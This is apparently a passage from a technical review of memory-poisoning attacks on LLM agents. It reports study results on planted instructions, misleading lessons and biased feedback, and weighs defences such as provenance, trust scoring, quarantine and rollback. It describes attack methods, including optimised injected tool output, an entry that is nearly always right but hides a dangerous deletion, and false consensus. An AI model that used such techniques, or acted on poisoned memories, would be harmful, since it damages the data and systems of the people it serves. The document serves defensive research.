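| Defence | Obvious attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Retraining CommandSans on memory attacks cut its false-alarm rate to 8.7%, and retraining PIGuard raised its overall detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%. But every version missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary content.

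### What happens after the first session

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text over much longer periods. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, with up to 60 sessions in a sequence. In the main test, they added one malicious instruction to a tool's output in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, and also had a model improve the attack for each system by trial and error. These are the results of the improved attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna:

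| Memory system | Harmful action in the first session | Harmful action in at least one later session | Later tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.1% | 9.3% |

With Graphiti, the attack seldom worked at first but affected a later session in almost a third of the sequences. A company that tested its agent for only one session would have missed most of the danger. Even without improvement, the attacks affected 8–21% of later tasks.

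The choice of model also mattered, so a company can't assume that a memory system will be equally safe after the company changes models. Under the improved attacks, GPT-5.4-mini took a harmful action in 0.3% of later tasks when it used Graphiti, but in 48.7% when it used Memora.

The attack was less effective when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then took a harmful action in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. The planted entry had to compete for retrieval, as a safety lesson does in a crowded store. But with Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of sequences. The agents also still did most of their ordinary work, so a company that measured only completed tasks would probably not have noticed the attack.

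Planted text also spread. When the agent acted on it, the memory system could store a record of that action as a new entry. With the improved attacks, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these derived entries. Deleting only the original would have left malicious text in those sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues leave testing defences to future work.

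### Misleading entries and biased feedback

A lesson can mislead without containing a malicious instruction. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) filled memories with a mixture of correct and misleading entries. Many of the misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a warning. One test had 108 requests for advice in areas such as healthcare and finance. Another had 83 tasks that required tools, along with records of earlier tasks that contained unsafe steps.

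Nine models each handled three related requests per case, and the system added every answer to the memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. The researchers also tried two defences. One was a reminder in the prompt to examine memories critically and reject unsafe advice. The other added a tool for correcting misleading entries and, in the advice test, a web search. These are the shares of unsafe responses, averaged over the nine models from the published rates:

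| Test | No defence | Safety reminder | Reminder and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, first request | 76.2% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| Advice, third request with biased feedback | 85.5% | 69.6% | 49.9% |
| Jobs, first request | 75.6% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Jobs, third request with biased feedback | 90.1% | 87.0% | 81.9% |

The reminder helped with advice but did little for jobs, so a general instruction to be careful isn't reliable protection. The correction tool worked better, especially where the model could also check claims on the web. Even then, most models got worse at spotting misleading entries from one request to the next.

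Bad feedback further increased how often the models gave unsafe advice on the third request, from 75.2% without it to 85.5% with it.

Memory caused much of the unsafe advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice on 27.3% of first requests without memory and 67.0% with it. But Xie and colleagues also tested two models on jobs without memory, and both were about as unsafe as they were with it, so we can learn little from those results about the effect of false lessons. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at recognising bad advice.

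### Trusting a case only after it proves itself

Researchers were working on bad stored cases long before anyone worried about poisoned agents. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) describes a program called IB3 that waits for evidence before it relies on a stored case. IB3 records how often each case gives the right answer for similar new problems. It then calculates a range of plausible values for the case's accuracy and another for how common the case's answer is overall.

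If the accuracy range lies entirely above the other range, the program accepts the case. If it lies entirely below, the program deletes the case. If the two overlap, the program waits. IB3 uses 90% confidence to accept a case but 75% to delete one, so accepting a case requires stronger evidence than deleting it.

Comparing a case's accuracy with how often its answer is right overall can protect cautious lessons. Suppose asking the owner was right for 50 of 500 past deletions, or 10%, and a case that recommends asking has been right four times out of ten. IB3 would accept this case because, by a standard formula, the lower limit of its accuracy is 19%, above the 12% upper limit for how often asking is right overall. IB3 would not accept a case that recommends deleting immediately and has been right nine times out of ten, because that is no better than always deleting. With the same counts,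 LiSA's gate would reject the first case and accept the second, because it compares every policy with a fixed threshold of 0.55.

Aha, Kibler and Albert compared IB3 with a program that kept every case and another that kept only the cases it had got wrong:

| Data | Keeps every case | Keeps only mistakes | IB3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% | 80.5% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% | 78.0% |
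| Noisy digital display | 70.5% | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| Votes in Congress | 91.8% | 90.9% | 91.6% |

IB3 was much better on the Hungarian data, where it used only 7.5% of the cases. The program that kept only mistakes did worst on all four datasets. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction looks like a mistake, so the program stored most of the bad labels. A lesson store that learns only from reported failures could have the same problem.

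IB3's main weakness for safety is that it can't tell an error from a rare but valid exception. It may also take a very long time to accept a lesson about an unusual accident, because it must first see enough similar cases. In one example, IB3 had to process 120 problems before it accepted a good case.

### Correcting everything that came from a bad entry

IB3 judges each case separately. In *Case Provenance*, Leake and Whitehead (2007) proposed recording each case's provenance, meaning where it came from and which earlier case the system adapted to produce it, so that when a case proves bad, the cases built from it can be repaired too. They thought this would be most useful where feedback is late or missing, and gave the example of a help desk that received responses from fewer than 8% of its users.

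The researchers tested the idea on programs that estimated house prices and the ages of abalone, a kind of sea snail. Each program started with 100 correct cases and solved 200 problems, and each new solution replaced a randomly chosen stored case. After each problem, a simulated expert corrected one randomly chosen case. Passing the correction on to related cases always helped, and the best methods reduced the error by 12–17% compared with correcting that case alone.

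Provenance was also useful for deciding which cases the expert should check. In another test, the expert always corrected the case that was the most adaptations away from a known right answer. This left 75% less error than random corrections for abalone and 82% less for houses. Both programs used crude adaptation methods, and the researchers expect smaller benefits where adaptation adds little error.

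The same method would work for lessons, although a model would have to rewrite the text. Suppose an agent stores the false lesson "the company can restore any table in the test database for thirty days". In fact, this is true only of the tables used for product demonstrations. By the time somebody notices, the agent has written three more lessons:

| Derived lesson | What it came from | After the correction |
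|---|---|---|
| Delete test tables without asking | The false lesson | Limited to demonstration tables |
| Delete tables on the analytics server without asking | The lesson about deleting test tables | Removed, because that server has no recovery period |
| Restore a scratch table before relying on recovery | The false lesson and a separate failed restore | Kept, because the failed restore still supports it |

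Without a record of each lesson's sources, an administrator who corrected the original would leave two dangerous permissions in the store. Deleting every lesson that mentioned recovery would remove the useful one and could still miss both permissions, since neither contains the word. In the 2007 experiments each case had only one parent, but a lesson may draw on several episodes. The system should therefore record all of a lesson's sources and test any rewritten version before using it.

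### When the errors are deliberate

Statistical gates work best if reports are independent. If 20% of reports are false and the errors are independent, the chance that all five confirmations LiSA needs are false is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if one person can send all five, the chance is the probability that this person is dishonest. LiSA's test with randomly flipped labels didn't cover this case.

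A gate could count people instead of reports, so that five complaints from one user count as one piece of evidence. This wouldn't stop an attacker with several accounts, or one false web page that five people quote in good faith. Xie and colleagues tested this kind of false consensus by having several sources endorse the same bad advice.

An attacker can also plant an entry that is almost always right. Suppose a lesson gives good advice on 999 tasks out of 1,000 and recommends a dangerous deletion on the other one. Its record would be excellent by the standards of both IB3 and LiSA, and sixteen randomly chosen tests would miss the problem 98% of the time. Tests designed to make the lesson fail would do better, but only if they included the situation the attacker had chosen.

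Judging the writer instead of the entry has a similar weakness. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that scores how much to trust each agent that writes to it. In one test, an agent wrote normally at first and then began adding contradictory content, and its trust score fell by 72%. This helps against a long attack, but an attacker who needs only one entry can behave well until writing it and then stop.

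Provenance doesn't depend on errors being independent, but it helps only after somebody has found a bad entry. It could even make an attack worse, because a system that automatically passes corrections on to every derived lesson will spread a false correction as efficiently as a true one. Leake and Whitehead assumed the expert was always right, so a company that adopts their method should control who can make corrections at least as strictly as who can add lessons.

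### Labels that record the source

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested whether labeling entries with their source can protect a memory. The test put 120 questions about long chat histories to an open-source system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. The attack added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the stored text, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

The system checked all 360 entries before storing them and rejected none. The same kind of check caught 83% of a set of hidden instructions, but the false statements contained no instructions to find. Even a good checker usually can't tell from a sentence alone whether a table's owner has approved its deletion. It needs another source, such as the owner or an approval log.

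The system also gave entries from trusted sources a better place in the search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranked them by

score = a × similarity + b × trust

The original conversations had a trust score of 0.7, and text from untrusted sources had a score of 0. A false entry therefore ranks above the true one if its similarity to the question is higher by more than 0.7 × b / a. In the test, the false entries' similarity was higher by 0.32 because their wording was close to the questions.

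| Weight on trust, b | Lead in similarity that trust can offset | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack, when the answer came from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% | Not tested |
| 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The default weight, 0.15, was too low to make a significant difference. The higher weight helped against the attack but made true information from untrusted sources almost impossible to find. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources, which would avoid excluding those sources completely. This is sensible but untested, and even one false entry could cause a bad deletion.

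For safety lessons, a company could also restrict entries by what they do, letting text from untrusted sources add checks but never remove them. False permissions would then have no effect, though a false warning could waste some time. Attackers could still plant enough warnings to make the agent useless, so the company would need to limit those too.

An agent can also lose labels when it rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a malicious web page in its own words. The summary looks like the agent's own note, and weeks later the agent follows it and leaks data. The paper's remedy is to give a note derived from an untrusted source no more authority than the source itself.

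*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) combines a similar rule with a score for the content:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If a web page has a source score of 0.2 and its confident wording gives it a content score of 0.9, the entry gets the lower score, 0.2. The paper finds that trust based only on content is easy to manipulate, since a confident tone can give a false statement a high score. Using the lower score prevents this, as long as the source score stays attached to the text through every summary and rewrite.

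### Limiting the damage

Restricting who can write to a store is the simplest defence, and the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES suggests it helps. But an attacker may not need special access. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* cites an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries to the agent and succeeded 76.8% of the time. An agent that turns every conversation into lessons effectively lets every user write to its store. A safer design would treat lessons drawn from conversations as proposals and use a separate process to decide which ones to store.

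A system can quarantine proposed lessons, storing them without treating them as true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that records what outsiders say as claims, storing "a message said that the owner had approved" instead of "the owner has approved". The system didn't assert any of the planted claims in 42 trials. This is encouraging, but the trials used only 14 different tests, and 14 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. Not asserting a claim is also easier than carrying out a long task without being influenced by it.

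*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents (2026)* describes a system that gives each entry a trust score before storing it and gradually lowers the score as the entry ages. Part of the score comes from comparing answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a company wouldn't normally have. Lowering trust with age is also a poor rule for safety lessons, because a true lesson about a rare accident would lose weight while a permission an attacker had just planted would still have its full score.

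A human reviewer can get facts that no filter has, for example by phoning the table's owner. But none of these studies measures how often reviewers catch planted lessons. The false statements in Karunanidhi's test looked ordinary, so a reviewer who saw only the text would probably approve many of them. Reviewers should also see the original source, and spend most of their time on lessons that remove a check, grant a permission or name somebody to trust. Microsoft recommends that people look through their assistants' saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which is practical for a few dozen personal facts but not for thousands of lessons.

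If a bad entry gets through anyway, a company can restore an earlier copy of the store. Suppose an agent stores three lessons a day and somebody discovers a planted one sixty days after it was stored. Restoring a copy from before then would remove about 180 lessons, most of them legitimate. If the store recorded the provenance of each lesson, meaning where it came from, the company could remove only the planted lesson and those derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that recording the source and version of each entry when it is written makes later audits and rollback possible. Reconstructing this information after an attack is much harder.

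Rollback repairs the lesson store but doesn't undo the agent's past actions. If a false approval led the agent to delete a live table, restoring the lessons won't bring the table back. For irreversible actions, the permission system should therefore require confirmation directly from the owner and ignore any approval that exists only in the agent's memory.
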